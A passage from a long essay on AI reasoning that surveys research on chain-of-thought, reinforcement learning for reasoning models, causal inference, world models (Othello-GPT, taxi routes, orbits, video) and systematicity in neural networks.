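The same researchers tried this on reasoning models that anyone can download. They let each model finish its chain of thought, replaced the chain with filler, and made the model answer immediately. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, scores fell by between 52 and 60 percentage points. On the 2024 problems from AIME, a harder competition, the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B fell by 82 points. Some of this loss could come from testing the models in a situation unlike any in their training. But shuffling the sentences of a chain lowered scores by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling its tokens lowered them as much as deleting the chain did. So the loss wasn't simply a reaction to an altered chain, and the models evidently used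 what the chain contained.

### How developers train reasoning models

Developers start with a base model, whose training text already included many worked solutions. They often train it next on a smaller set of well-written solutions. They then use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

One common method, GRPO, comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, and each attempt gets a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it isn't. The training program then compares each attempt with the rest of the group:

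advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose two attempts out of eight are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes every token in the right attempts a little more likely and every token in the wrong ones a little less likely. Some useless steps get credit, but over millions of attempts the steps that tend to lead to right answers gain the most probability. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

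In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that this was enough to improve a base model's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6 to 71 percent, without any training on worked examples in between. The chains grew longer during training, and the model began to recheck its work and start again when something looked wrong, although nobody had programmed it to do so.

Reinforcement learning seems partly to bring out ways of working that the base model had already picked up from text. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that models without this training did about as well as reasoning models on MATH-500 when they could use the same number of tokens on repeated attempts and only one had to be right. The reasoning models did better on AIME. Rulin Shao and colleagues found that even random rewards raised one Qwen model's MATH-500 score by about 21 points, though other model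 families gained little.

But this training can't remove the limit on a single pass. He and colleagues used GRPO and two similar methods on small networks that tracked 32 rearrangements. The networks were right 71 to 80 percent of the time with their chains, and no better than chance without them.

### Longer multiplications

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-known evidence against written steps. GPT-4 got 59 percent of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. To rule out lack of practice as the cause of the errors, the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications, covering every size up to three digits by three or four digits by two. It was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. Training it on written-out steps gave the same result, as did a $50,000 training run that continued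 long after the model had stopped improving.

Dziri and colleagues concluded that such models match pieces of a problem to pieces they have seen, without learning the method. Some of the wrong answers had the right first and last digits, which depend mostly on the first and last digits of the two numbers. *CoT is Not True Reasoning* (2025) makes the broader claim that a chain of thought only makes a model imitate the form of reasoning.

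Children learn long multiplication by imitation too, and someone who imitates the method correctly gets the right product. The more serious problem is that GPT-3 couldn't extend what it had imitated to longer numbers. This failure seems to have come from the model and its training, since Feng and colleagues' small networks extended their written method to longer inputs than they had practised. When Deng tested OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini in early 2025, it multiplied numbers of up to about 13 digits fairly reliably, which few people could do without a mistake, even on paper.

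### Changed numbers and small kiwis

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) asked whether models had learned to solve school word problems or only to recognise particular ones. They turned 100 problems from a popular test into templates and made 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions. GPT-4o lost less than one point, while one small model lost about nine.

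Adding an irrelevant remark lowered scores far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Several models subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Remarks like this lowered the worst-affected model's score by about 66 points and GPT-4o's by 32. The score of OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, fell by 17.5 points.

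We would expect these mistakes if a model recognises "but five of them" as a cue for subtraction. Schoolchildren make similar mistakes, because every number in a school problem is usually there for a reason. Later reasoning models get the kiwi problem right, but it has probably appeared in their training data by now. FrontierMath is better evidence, because mathematicians write new problems for it and keep most of them private. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score there can't be the result of having seen the same problems with other numbers.

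### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues tested models on puzzles they could make longer without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *N* disks, this takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying pairs of people across a river. The researchers took 25 samples from each model at each puzzle size and let most models write up to 64,000 tokens.

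Reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium size, but beyond some size every model's accuracy fell to almost zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, and began to fail at eight, which takes 255. As the puzzles neared the size where accuracy collapsed, the models wrote less, although they were well under their length limit. Giving them the solution method didn't help. Claude also made mistakes within about four moves on a river crossing puzzle that takes only 11, perhaps because there are fewer worked examples of that puzzle online.

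*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the model Claude Opus, identified a clear error in the test. The river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so models had scored zero on puzzles that can't be solved. Lawsen also blamed limits on output length, but a hard limit can't explain failures at eight or nine disks, because at about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12. In a revised version, Lawsen instead argued that models stop early, and quoted one that stopped "to avoid making this too long".

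Small slips could explain much of the rest. If a model gets each token right with probability *p*, the chance that *T* tokens contain no mistake is

P(no mistake) = *p*ᵀ

Solving eight disks takes about 2,550 tokens. To succeed half the time, a model needs a per-token accuracy *p* of about 0.9997, or one slip in roughly 3,700 tokens. Nobody would notice a slip that rare in an essay, but here it ruins the answer. The formula assumes that the model never catches its own mistakes, so it underestimates how often models that check their work will succeed.

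Two later experiments help to separate the explanations. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave reasoning models only river puzzles that have a solution, and the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. The models still had trouble with the tower at around eight disks. Elliot Meyerson and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini, which is not a reasoning model, solve the tower with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. In each call, they gave the model the current position and the method, and it produced one move. They chose each move by a vote among several calls, and the whole solution contained no mistakes.

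The model didn't organise this by itself, since people had written the software that passed the position along and counted the votes. But every move came from a recogniser responding to the current position, as in the 1986 account of multiplication. The models had failed because they couldn't make hundreds of moves in a row without a mistake. That is a problem of reliability, which has improved a great deal since 2025. Long mathematical proofs also require reliability, and the best models now write them.

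### What is left of the four readings

If the conjecture about TC⁰ is true, transformers can't compute everything in one pass. A deep enough network could in principle handle all problems of limited length, and defenders of the one-pass claim could reply that people face no others. But Qwen3-32B, which has 64 layers, did no better than guessing among the 60 possible orientations when it had to follow just four rotations of an object without writing anything. With its full chain of thought, it got 62 percent right. People can't follow long series at a glance either, but general intelligence includes what they can do with time and paper.

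The second reading, in which the recogniser runs repeatedly and reads what it has written, is much stronger. A transformer that writes can, in principle, carry out any method that a computer could carry out in a reasonable number of steps. Critics can therefore no longer argue that long reasoning needs a different kind of machine simply because recognition is too shallow. They can still argue that training won't find the right methods or that errors will accumulate, but the evidence on both points has increasingly gone against them. They can also fairly say that the written text is a memory, and so an extra component, though it is a very simple one that does none of the reasoning.

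The results are mixed for the third reading, that training forms the missing components inside the network. Training did form the two paths for adding 36 and 59 without anyone designing them. But any mechanism inside a transformer has to finish within its layers, so a planner or simulator, if the network contains one, can compute only a limited number of dependent steps in one pass. To go further, the network must write something down.

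None of these theorems counts against the fourth reading, in which a recogniser builds tools to do what it can't do itself. Lawsen asked several models to write a program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi instead of listing all 32,767 moves. Nearly all of their programs were correct, although he ran only a few trials.

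## World models and causes

Working in steps helps only if the steps are right, and for many problems a step involves predicting what an action would do. A world model makes such predictions, including for actions nobody has tried, and LeCun would include one as a separate module. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of cause and effect, raised the more basic problem that observing the world isn't enough for a pattern-recognition system to determine what would happen if the system changed something.

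### Watching a switch and pushing it

Pearl sorts questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). The aspirin examples are from *Causal Machine Learning* (2022).

- **Association:** what does seeing one thing tell us about another? A customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss.
- **Intervention:** what happens if we change something? If someone with a headache takes an aspirin, will the headache go away?
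- **Counterfactual:** what would have happened otherwise? The headache went away, but would it have gone without the aspirin?

Imagine two rooms, each with a switch and a lamp. X is 1 when the switch is up, and Y is 1 when the lamp is lit. In the wired room, the switch controls the lamp through a faulty connection. In the unwired room, the switch does nothing. A hidden timer, on half the time, moves the switch and also controls the lamp. The switch always follows the timer, and the lamp follows it 80 percent of the time. Someone who only watches will record the same frequencies in both rooms:

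| | Lamp lit (Y = 1) | Lamp dark (Y = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Switch up (X = 1) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Switch down (X = 0) | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Y is therefore 1 with probability 0.8 when X is 1, and 0.2 when X is 0. Now we push the switch up by hand, which Pearl writes as do(X = 1). In the wired room the lamp responds as before:

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.8

In the unwired room our hand overrides the timer's effect on the switch but not its effect on the lamp, and the timer is still on only half the time:

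P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5

A year of watching would not tell us which room we were in, but a few minutes of pushing the switch would.

Experiments can leave counterfactual questions open in the same way. The fault in the wired room might reverse the lamp 20 percent of the time, or it might leave the lamp stuck on 20 percent of the time, stuck off 20 percent, and working normally for the other 60. With either fault, the lamp is lit 80 percent of the time when we push the switch up and 20 percent when we push it down. But if the switch is up and the lamp is lit, the probability that the lamp would have been dark with the switch down depends on the fault. With the reversing fault, it is 100 percent, because the connection can't have been reversed at that moment. With the sticking fault, the lamp was either working normally or stuck on, so the probability is 0.6 / 0.8,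 or 75 percent.

Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general version of this, the causal hierarchy theorem. According to Richens and Everitt's summary in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), observational data are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) makes the stronger point that such data never determine all the answers without added assumptions.

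### What the theorem rules out

Pearl concluded that a system that only fits observed data can't get beyond the level of association, whatever its objective. But the theorem is about data, so it applies to people too. A physicist watching the two rooms through a window couldn't tell them apart, and neither could a recogniser with a causal reasoning module attached. Each would need an experiment or an assumption, such as that nothing hidden affects both the switch and the lamp. Because the theorem shows that some data are not enough for anyone, it gives no reason to think that a recogniser lacks a component.

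Language models' training data include many experiments. People write that they pushed the switch and the lamp stayed dark, or that they changed a line of code and the program stopped crashing. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental, not observational, for someone who only reads the paper. A model trained to predict the results section gets a lower loss if it can infer what the intervention did.

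A system that can act can also run experiments. Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to do this purely by imitation. They recorded an expert program working on systems of five variables, A to E, whose causal links changed each time. The expert set each variable in turn, watched what changed, and then chose the setting that would raise a target variable the most. The network learned to copy the expert's actions and never acted itself during training. D never influenced E in the recordings, even indirectly, but in the test it was the strongest influence on E. The network ran its experiments, found the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than simpler rules did, such as repeating whichever action had given the best result so far.

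They also tested DeepMind's Chinchilla, a language model trained only on text. In a game, either colour, shape or texture determined which object earned a reward, and the model had to choose experiments to find out which property mattered. Its prompt contained four worked games, which between them depended on only two of the three properties. The model could handle games that depended on the third, but only when the worked games included explanations or written reasoning.

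These were small systems without feedback loops, and the training data included an expert's experiments. Pearl is still right that somebody has to intervene, but the learner doesn't have to be the one who does it, at least while it is learning how to experiment.

### Why a capable agent must have a model

Two theorems from Google DeepMind suggest that an agent with general abilities can't do without a world model. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, had argued in 1991 that a robot that keeps sensing and reacting needs no internal copy of the world, because the world is its own best model.

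Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that copes well with enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has had a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment with random decisions. To keep deciding well after any change like this, the doctor must know how the treatment, diseases and symptoms affect one another.

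The proof extracts the causal model from the agent's decisions. Suppose a doctor would prescribe a drug on one ward but not on another. If we mix patients from the two wards in different proportions, we can use the proportion at which the doctor's decision flips to compare the drug's benefits on the two wards. With enough mixtures, we can reconstruct the whole causal model for almost every environment.

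The assumptions are demanding. The agent has to do well under a very large set of changes, covering every variable in the environment, and its decision can't alter the environment. The second condition fits diagnosis but excludes most of what we would call acting. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model has small errors and may miss weak causal links.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, dealt with agents whose actions do change things. Their environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads to the next state with a fixed probability. The agent receives goals made up of sub-goals, sometimes with a choice between two routes. A maintenance robot, for instance, might either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer. To discover the probability *P* that a particular action has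 a particular result, we can question the agent like this:

1. Give it a goal it can reach in two ways. It can turn left and then get the result at most *k* times in 100 tries, or turn right and then get it more than *k* times.
2. A competent agent starts with the turn that gives it the better chance.
3. Start with *k* at 0, where turning right is usually better, and raise it until the agent switches to turning left.
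4. If it switches at about 30, *P* is about 0.3.

If the agent can handle goals with up to *n* sub-goals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, then

|estimate − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

With *P* at 0.3 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals with 101 sub-goals and 0.007 for goals with 10,001. So an agent that can carry out longer plans must have a more accurate model, even if it often fails. An agent that cares only about the next moment doesn't need a model. Richens and colleagues constructed such an agent whose choices are the best possible whatever the probabilities are, so the probabilities can't be inferred from its choices.

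This theorem assumes that the agent sees the complete state, never chooses at random, and can reach any state from any other, and that the probabilities stay the same. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extended the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half.

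Richens and colleagues acknowledge, however, that they proved only that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, not that the agent uses one to plan. A gigantic table listing the best action for every goal would also satisfy the theorem. So a general agent must have the information in a world model, but not necessarily a separate component for it. Researchers have to examine a trained network's internals to find out what it contains.

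### A board inside a network

Othello is a board game in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 grid and flip any opposing discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, without the board, the rules or any indication that the squares formed a grid. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate on unseen games was still 0.02 percent when the researchers left one of the four possible openings out of the training games.

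*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the network to a crow that sits outside a window and hears two people call out their Othello moves. After many games, the crow starts to call out legal moves. The players find two kinds of seeds outside, laid out in a grid that matches their board.

To test whether the network represented the board, Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that predict the contents of each square from the network's internal numbers. The best probe was wrong about 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 26 percent for probes on an untrained network. But a probe only establishes an association between those numbers and the board, and the network might carry the information without using it.

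So the researchers adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe read one disc as the other colour, then let the network finish its prediction. They compared the predicted moves with the legal moves for the altered board, counting both missing and wrong moves as errors. The predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 if the edit had no effect. The edits worked just as well for positions that no legal game can reach, where the average was 0.06.

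This is good evidence for the third reading of "enough", on which training forms the missing components without anyone designing them. It also shows how easily researchers can overlook such a component. Linear probes, the simplest kind, had been wrong on at least 20 percent of squares. Neel Nanda and colleagues found out why in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). The network records pieces as "mine" and "yours" from the point of view of the player to move, rather than as black and white, and linear probes worked once the researchers tested for that distinction.

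### Taxi routes through an impossible city

Othello-GPT's legal moves would have been weak evidence of a world model without the edits. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an imaginary game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000 discs. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move more than 99 percent of the time, because the columns are rarely full.

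They suggested a stricter test. If two routes lead to the same corner and have the same destination, a system with a proper map should allow the same continuations from there. The test gives a score from 0 to 1. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan. Some learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with distances altered to imitate traffic, and some from random wandering.

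| Training routes | Legal next turns | Current corner readable by a probe | Same-corner score | Valid routes when 10% of turns are random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | Nearly 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 8% |
| Shortest, with traffic | Nearly 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 3% |
| Random wandering | Nearly 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 100% |

The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97 percent of new trips, so it appeared to know the city. But when random legal detours replaced 1 percent of its turns, only about 69 percent of its routes were valid. Vafa and colleagues drew the map that best fitted the routes of the network trained on random routes. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. A map drawn from correct routes, with random errors added at the network's error rate, was much more accurate, so random mistakes alone don't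 explain the impossible streets.

I would give the detour results more weight than the map. The network trained on random routes failed the same-corner test half the time, but it handled detours almost perfectly, even when they made up half of all turns. The difference came from the training data, because random routes mostly show what happens after a wrong turn, which shortest routes never do. Similarly, in Othello, the network trained on random games did well on the stricter tests, but the one trained on championship games did poorly and failed as soon as someone forced unexpected moves on it.

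Large language models had similar gaps. Vafa and colleagues gave several of them puzzles about who sits in which of three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted a further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. It scored 0.21 out of 1 on this test. Current models may not do as badly, since they are far better at such puzzles and can write out the possible arrangements.

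### The wrong law of gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, which allowed accurate predictions without explaining the motion. Isaac Newton explained it with a force that depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learned to predict planets' orbits would also learn Newton's law of gravitation. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, and its predictions were almost perfect. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its outputs. The search produced a different nonsensical formula for each sample of solar systems. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When the researchers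 gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law.

This shows that a predictor can be excellent without having the model a physicist would want, but it doesn't show that the network had no model. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so every orbit was an ellipse, and a system can continue ellipses accurately without computing a force. Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello, where a network learned as much about the board as its task required. When it reconstructed the board incorrectly, the wrong board often still had exactly the right legal moves.

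Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, got a transformer to learn the force by changing three things about the training:

1. The earlier network had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate that neighbouring tokens were close together in space. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers.
2. Small errors then built up as the network predicted from its own predictions, so they added noise to the training data to make it more robust.
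3. They let the network see only the most recent positions. Two are enough in Newton's physics, because together they give the planet's location and velocity.

The network fitted an ellipse and continued it when given a long history, but formed an internal representation of the force when given a short one. This still supports the third reading, because nobody gave the network the law of gravity. However, people chose the restriction that led it to represent the force, and they knew what they were hoping to find. They wouldn't have that knowledge to guide them if the law were unknown.

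### World models from video

Video contains much more information than text about how things move, and several companies now train world models on it. Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta tested V-JEPA, the predecessor of the system that guided a robot arm, with a method that psychologists use on babies. They showed it pairs of clips, one of them impossible, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and measured which clip it predicted worse. On one standard set, V-JEPA picked out the impossible clip about 98 percent of the time, but it did much worse on others. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) cites work by Saman Motamed and colleagues showing that video generators that produce very convincing pictures still break basic laws of physics.

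Video alone also leaves the problem of the two rooms unsolved, since a film of the switch and lamp looks the same in both. Recordings of actions help with this. In 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained Dreamer 4 on about 2,500 hours of people playing Minecraft. Only a small part of the video needed a record of the players' key presses. It then practised entirely inside its own predictions of the game. In the real game, it sometimes found diamonds, which can take more than 20,000 actions.

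But an agent can succeed at a task even if its world model predicts poorly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a world model faithful if it meets two conditions. Its internal state must determine the real state, and the internal state it predicts for the next step must match the one it would form by observing the world at that step. They tested three leading designs in simple simulations, such as swinging up a pole on a cart. Agents that learned from images could earn high rewards even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. The errors arose mostly because a still image doesn't show how fast something is moving.

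In one of the designs, TD-MPC2, other parts of the agent made up for the bad predictions. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the parts that estimate rewards and choose actions, then planned with the learned predictions alone. On the pendulum and the pole, the image-trained agents' scores dropped sharply, while agents with accurate predictions did as well as before. The full agents' success despite bad predictions is compatible with the DeepMind theorems, because an agent that only swings up a pole is far from general.

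### Having a world model to some degree

Researchers use "world model" to mean different things, which explains some of their disagreements. For Li and colleagues, it is a record of the current state, such as the board position in a game. For Richens and colleagues, it is a set of predictions about what each action leads to. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) proposes that a network has a world model if its computation passes through a simplified description of the world that isn't a trivial consequence of the data or the task. In the paper's example, a robot vacuum cleaner turns its camera picture into a position on a simplified floor plan and uses that position to decide how to move. If the camera already showed the floor plan, finding one inside the network wouldn't count, because it could have been copied directly from the data.

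A world model is useful for general intelligence if the system's answers depend on it, as the edits to Othello-GPT showed, and if it gives the right answers in new situations, such as when a road is closed or a question is about something other than the next move. Both should be tested, and both are matters of degree. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the error in an agent's world model shrinks gradually as the agent gets better, and an agent can perform very well with almost no model of rare events. The taxi networks ranged from useless to nearly perfect on detours, though none had a correct map.

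People's world models are patchy as well. In 1980 Michael McCloskey and colleagues asked students to draw the path of a ball shot out of a curved tube. Many drew a curved path, but the ball goes straight once it leaves the tube. The same students could presumably catch a ball, which requires good predictions in familiar situations.

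## Symbols, variables and combination

A model of the world has to keep track of which things are there and which thing does what. A dog chasing a cat involves the same animals as a cat chasing a dog, but we expect different things to happen next. Computer programs handle this with variables. The rule "if x chases y, then y runs away" works for any two animals once the program has attached one to x and the other to y. Attaching a particular value to a general role is called variable binding. Since the 1980s, critics have argued that neural networks either can't do it or can do it only if someone builds it in.

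### John loves Mary, Mary loves John

The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the best-known version of this argument in their 1988 paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They argued that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, and they called this property of thought systematicity. A tourist with a phrase book lacks it, because he can memorise how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers never have gaps like that. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected such gaps to be rare in animals too, so that an animal that can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle can usually also learn to pick the reverse.

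Their argument goes like this:

1. The ability to think one thought comes with the ability to think others made of the same parts.
2. This is what we would expect if thoughts are built from symbols that can change places, as words do in a sentence.
3. A connectionist network could represent "John loves Mary" with units that have nothing to do with those for "Mary loves John", so it could easily have one thought without the other.
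4. A network therefore either fails to explain systematicity, or explains it by containing a symbol system, in which case it is no alternative to symbols.

*Systematicity redux* describes the last step as a dilemma for connectionists. It is a dilemma for people who want a theory of the mind without symbols. It is much less of a problem for people who want to build general intelligence, because on the third reading, training may produce the symbols.

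The second step is also weaker than it looks because a symbol system can have gaps too, as the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa pointed out. For example, a grammar could allow "John" only before the verb. Systematicity requires rules that treat all names alike, and using symbols doesn't guarantee such rules.

### Sentences as sums of products

Paul Smolensky, a connectionist, took a position between the two sides. In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988), he proposed that the mind computes with numbers and that symbolic rules describe the results at a higher level, usually only approximately. He admitted that it was far from clear whether networks were powerful enough for high-level thought, but he worked out how a network could represent who loves whom and published the full method in 1990.

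In Smolensky's method, the elements of a sentence are fillers and their positions are roles. Each filler and each role has its own list of numbers. To bind a filler to a role, we multiply every number in one list by every number in the other, which gives a grid. The symbol for this operation is ⊗. The grids then add up to a representation of the sentence:

John loves Mary = John ⊗ lover + loves ⊗ verb + Mary ⊗ loved

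Mary loves John = Mary ⊗ lover + loves ⊗ verb + John ⊗ loved

Suppose John is (1, 2), Mary is (3, 1), the role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved is (1, −1). We can leave out the verb because it adds the same amount to both sentences.

```
                    lover      loved       sum

John loves Mary     1  1       3 -3       4 -2
                    2  2   +   1 -1   =   3  1

Mary loves John     3  3       1 -1       4  2
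                    1  1   +   2 -2   =   3 -1
```

If we had just added John's numbers to Mary's, both sentences would have given (4, 3). The products distinguish the sentences and also let us recover the names. To find the lover, we add the two numbers in each row and halve the result. For the first sentence this gives (4 − 2) / 2 = 1 and (3 + 1) / 2 = 2, which is John. To find the loved one, we subtract the second number in each row from the first and halve the result, which gives (3, 1), or Mary. The same arithmetic works for any names, so a network that uses it for one sentence can use it for the other.

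Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that this shows only that a network could be systematic, since nothing forces it to use such a code. They also objected that John's numbers don't appear anywhere in the final grid, so it was hard to see how the part that stands for John could affect what the network does. At the time, nobody could train a network on enough language to find out.

### Copying odd numbers

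In experiments published in 1998, Gary Marcus tested how a simple network handles new examples. He trained it to copy binary numbers, but only even ones, which end in 0. It learned to turn 0110 into 0110 and 1010 into 1010. When he gave it an odd number such as 1111, it typically answered 1110. People who see a few of the even examples usually copy 1111 correctly.

The cause is gradient descent. The slope for each weight is the product of its input and an error signal, which measures how far the unit's output is from its target. The last input is always 0 during training, so the slope for every weight from it is 0, and those weights keep their random starting values. The target for the last output is also always 0, so training lowers that unit's bias until it outputs 0 for any input. The other output units have learned to copy, but they have their own weights, so their learning doesn't help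 the last unit.

The network's answer is defensible, because the examples fit the rule "copy the first three digits and write 0" just as well as they fit "copy". People prefer "copy" because they have copied things before. But Marcus was right that this network had no way to learn one rule that applied to every position. He explains in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018) that someone who learns x = y + 2 can apply it to any y, while networks without variables need large samples to approximate such a rule. He thought networks could have variables, but that only those with machinery for them would succeed.

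A transformer avoids this failure because it uses the same weights at every position in the text. Whatever it learns about copying the first digit also applies to the last. Marcus could fairly reply that designers chose to share the weights, so the sharing is a small piece of built-in structure.

### Learning to jump twice

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested more powerful networks on SCAN, a tiny language whose 13 words form 20,910 commands. Each command corresponds to a series of actions. For example, "jump around right" means turning right and jumping, four times. Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of recurrent networks on some of the commands and tested them on the rest.

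| Commands kept out of training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| All those that take more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" combined with other words | 90.3% |
| "Jump" combined with other words | 1.2% |

The random fifth was easy because the networks had seen nearly all the pieces of each command elsewhere. "Turn left" was fairly easy because turning left is also part of "walk left" and many other commands. But the networks had seen jumping only in the one-word command "jump", and almost none could work out "jump twice", despite having seen "run twice" and "walk twice".

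Lake and Baroni looked at how one network represented the words. On a similarity scale where 1 means two representations point in the same direction, "run" and "look" scored 0.73, while "jump" and its closest command scored only 0.15. So the network hadn't learned that jumping was the same sort of thing as running. A person who understood "twice" would hardly need eight examples of "jump" in combination, but with eight in the training set, the network's accuracy on the other combinations was only 38 percent. With 32, it was 88 percent.

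*Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply, objects that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalization. Lake and Baroni themselves conceded that a network might lack evidence that "jump" behaves like "walk". The objection is reasonable for the 1.2 percent result, but less so for the 38 percent result. The networks also made odd mistakes, such as one that correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left". Convolutional networks later did better, but *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) reports that their errors were still unsystematic, so they hadn't fully mastered any of the rules.

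Some researchers concluded that they should build more structure into their networks. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a network that processes the arrangement of words separately from their meanings. This network did substantially better on SCAN than other recurrent networks.

### Practising combination

Lake and Baroni then tried changing the training instead. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), they gave people and a small transformer the same puzzles in an invented language. The examples might show that "dax" means a red circle, "dax fep" means three red circles, and "zup" means a yellow circle. The solver must then work out that "zup fep" means three yellow circles, although "zup" has never appeared with "fep".

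The network practised on a long series of such puzzles. The words changed their meanings from one puzzle to the next, so memorising that "dax" is red was useless, and the network had to learn how to work out the meanings from the examples and combine them. In the main test, people gave the answer that strict rules require about 81 percent of the time, and the network about 82 percent. Devitt, writing for New York University, reported that both did better than GPT-4, the leading language model at the time. The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, but Lake and Baroni had put such mistakes into its training, which makes the similarity less impressive.

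On SCAN, a network trained in this way got fewer than 1 percent of the new "jump" commands wrong, but it failed completely on commands that needed longer series of actions than it had practised. So a standard design can learn to combine words as people do without an added mechanism for variables, but here it learned only the kinds of combination that its training rewarded. People had designed that training to reward combination, so the result doesn't show whether training on ordinary text would have the same effect, which is the more important question for the third reading.

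### Variables inside language models

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied the internal workings of 13 open-weight models. The task was to complete patterns made of random word fragments. In an ABA pattern, the third item repeats the first, as in "iac ilege iac". In an ABB pattern, it repeats the second. Each prompt contained two examples of one pattern and the start of a third, such as "ks ixe", for the model to finish. Because the fragments were random, knowing which ones usually occur together didn't help. Meta's Llama-3.1 70B got 95 percent right.

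Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads, which are small units that fetch information from other positions in the text. Yang and colleagues found three kinds that work in sequence:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, compare the items in each example and label the last one according to whether it matches the first or the second. The labels work like the variables A and B.
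2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, read the series of labels and predict the next one.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, look up which item in the unfinished example has that label, and output it.

To test this, the researchers made pairs of prompts in which the same item played different roles, then moved the output of particular heads from one prompt to the other. If a head carries the label, moving its output should change the answer from "ks" to "ixe", and the answer tended to shift that way. When they switched off the heads that mattered most, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. Switching off other heads in the same layers had little effect until almost all of them were off.

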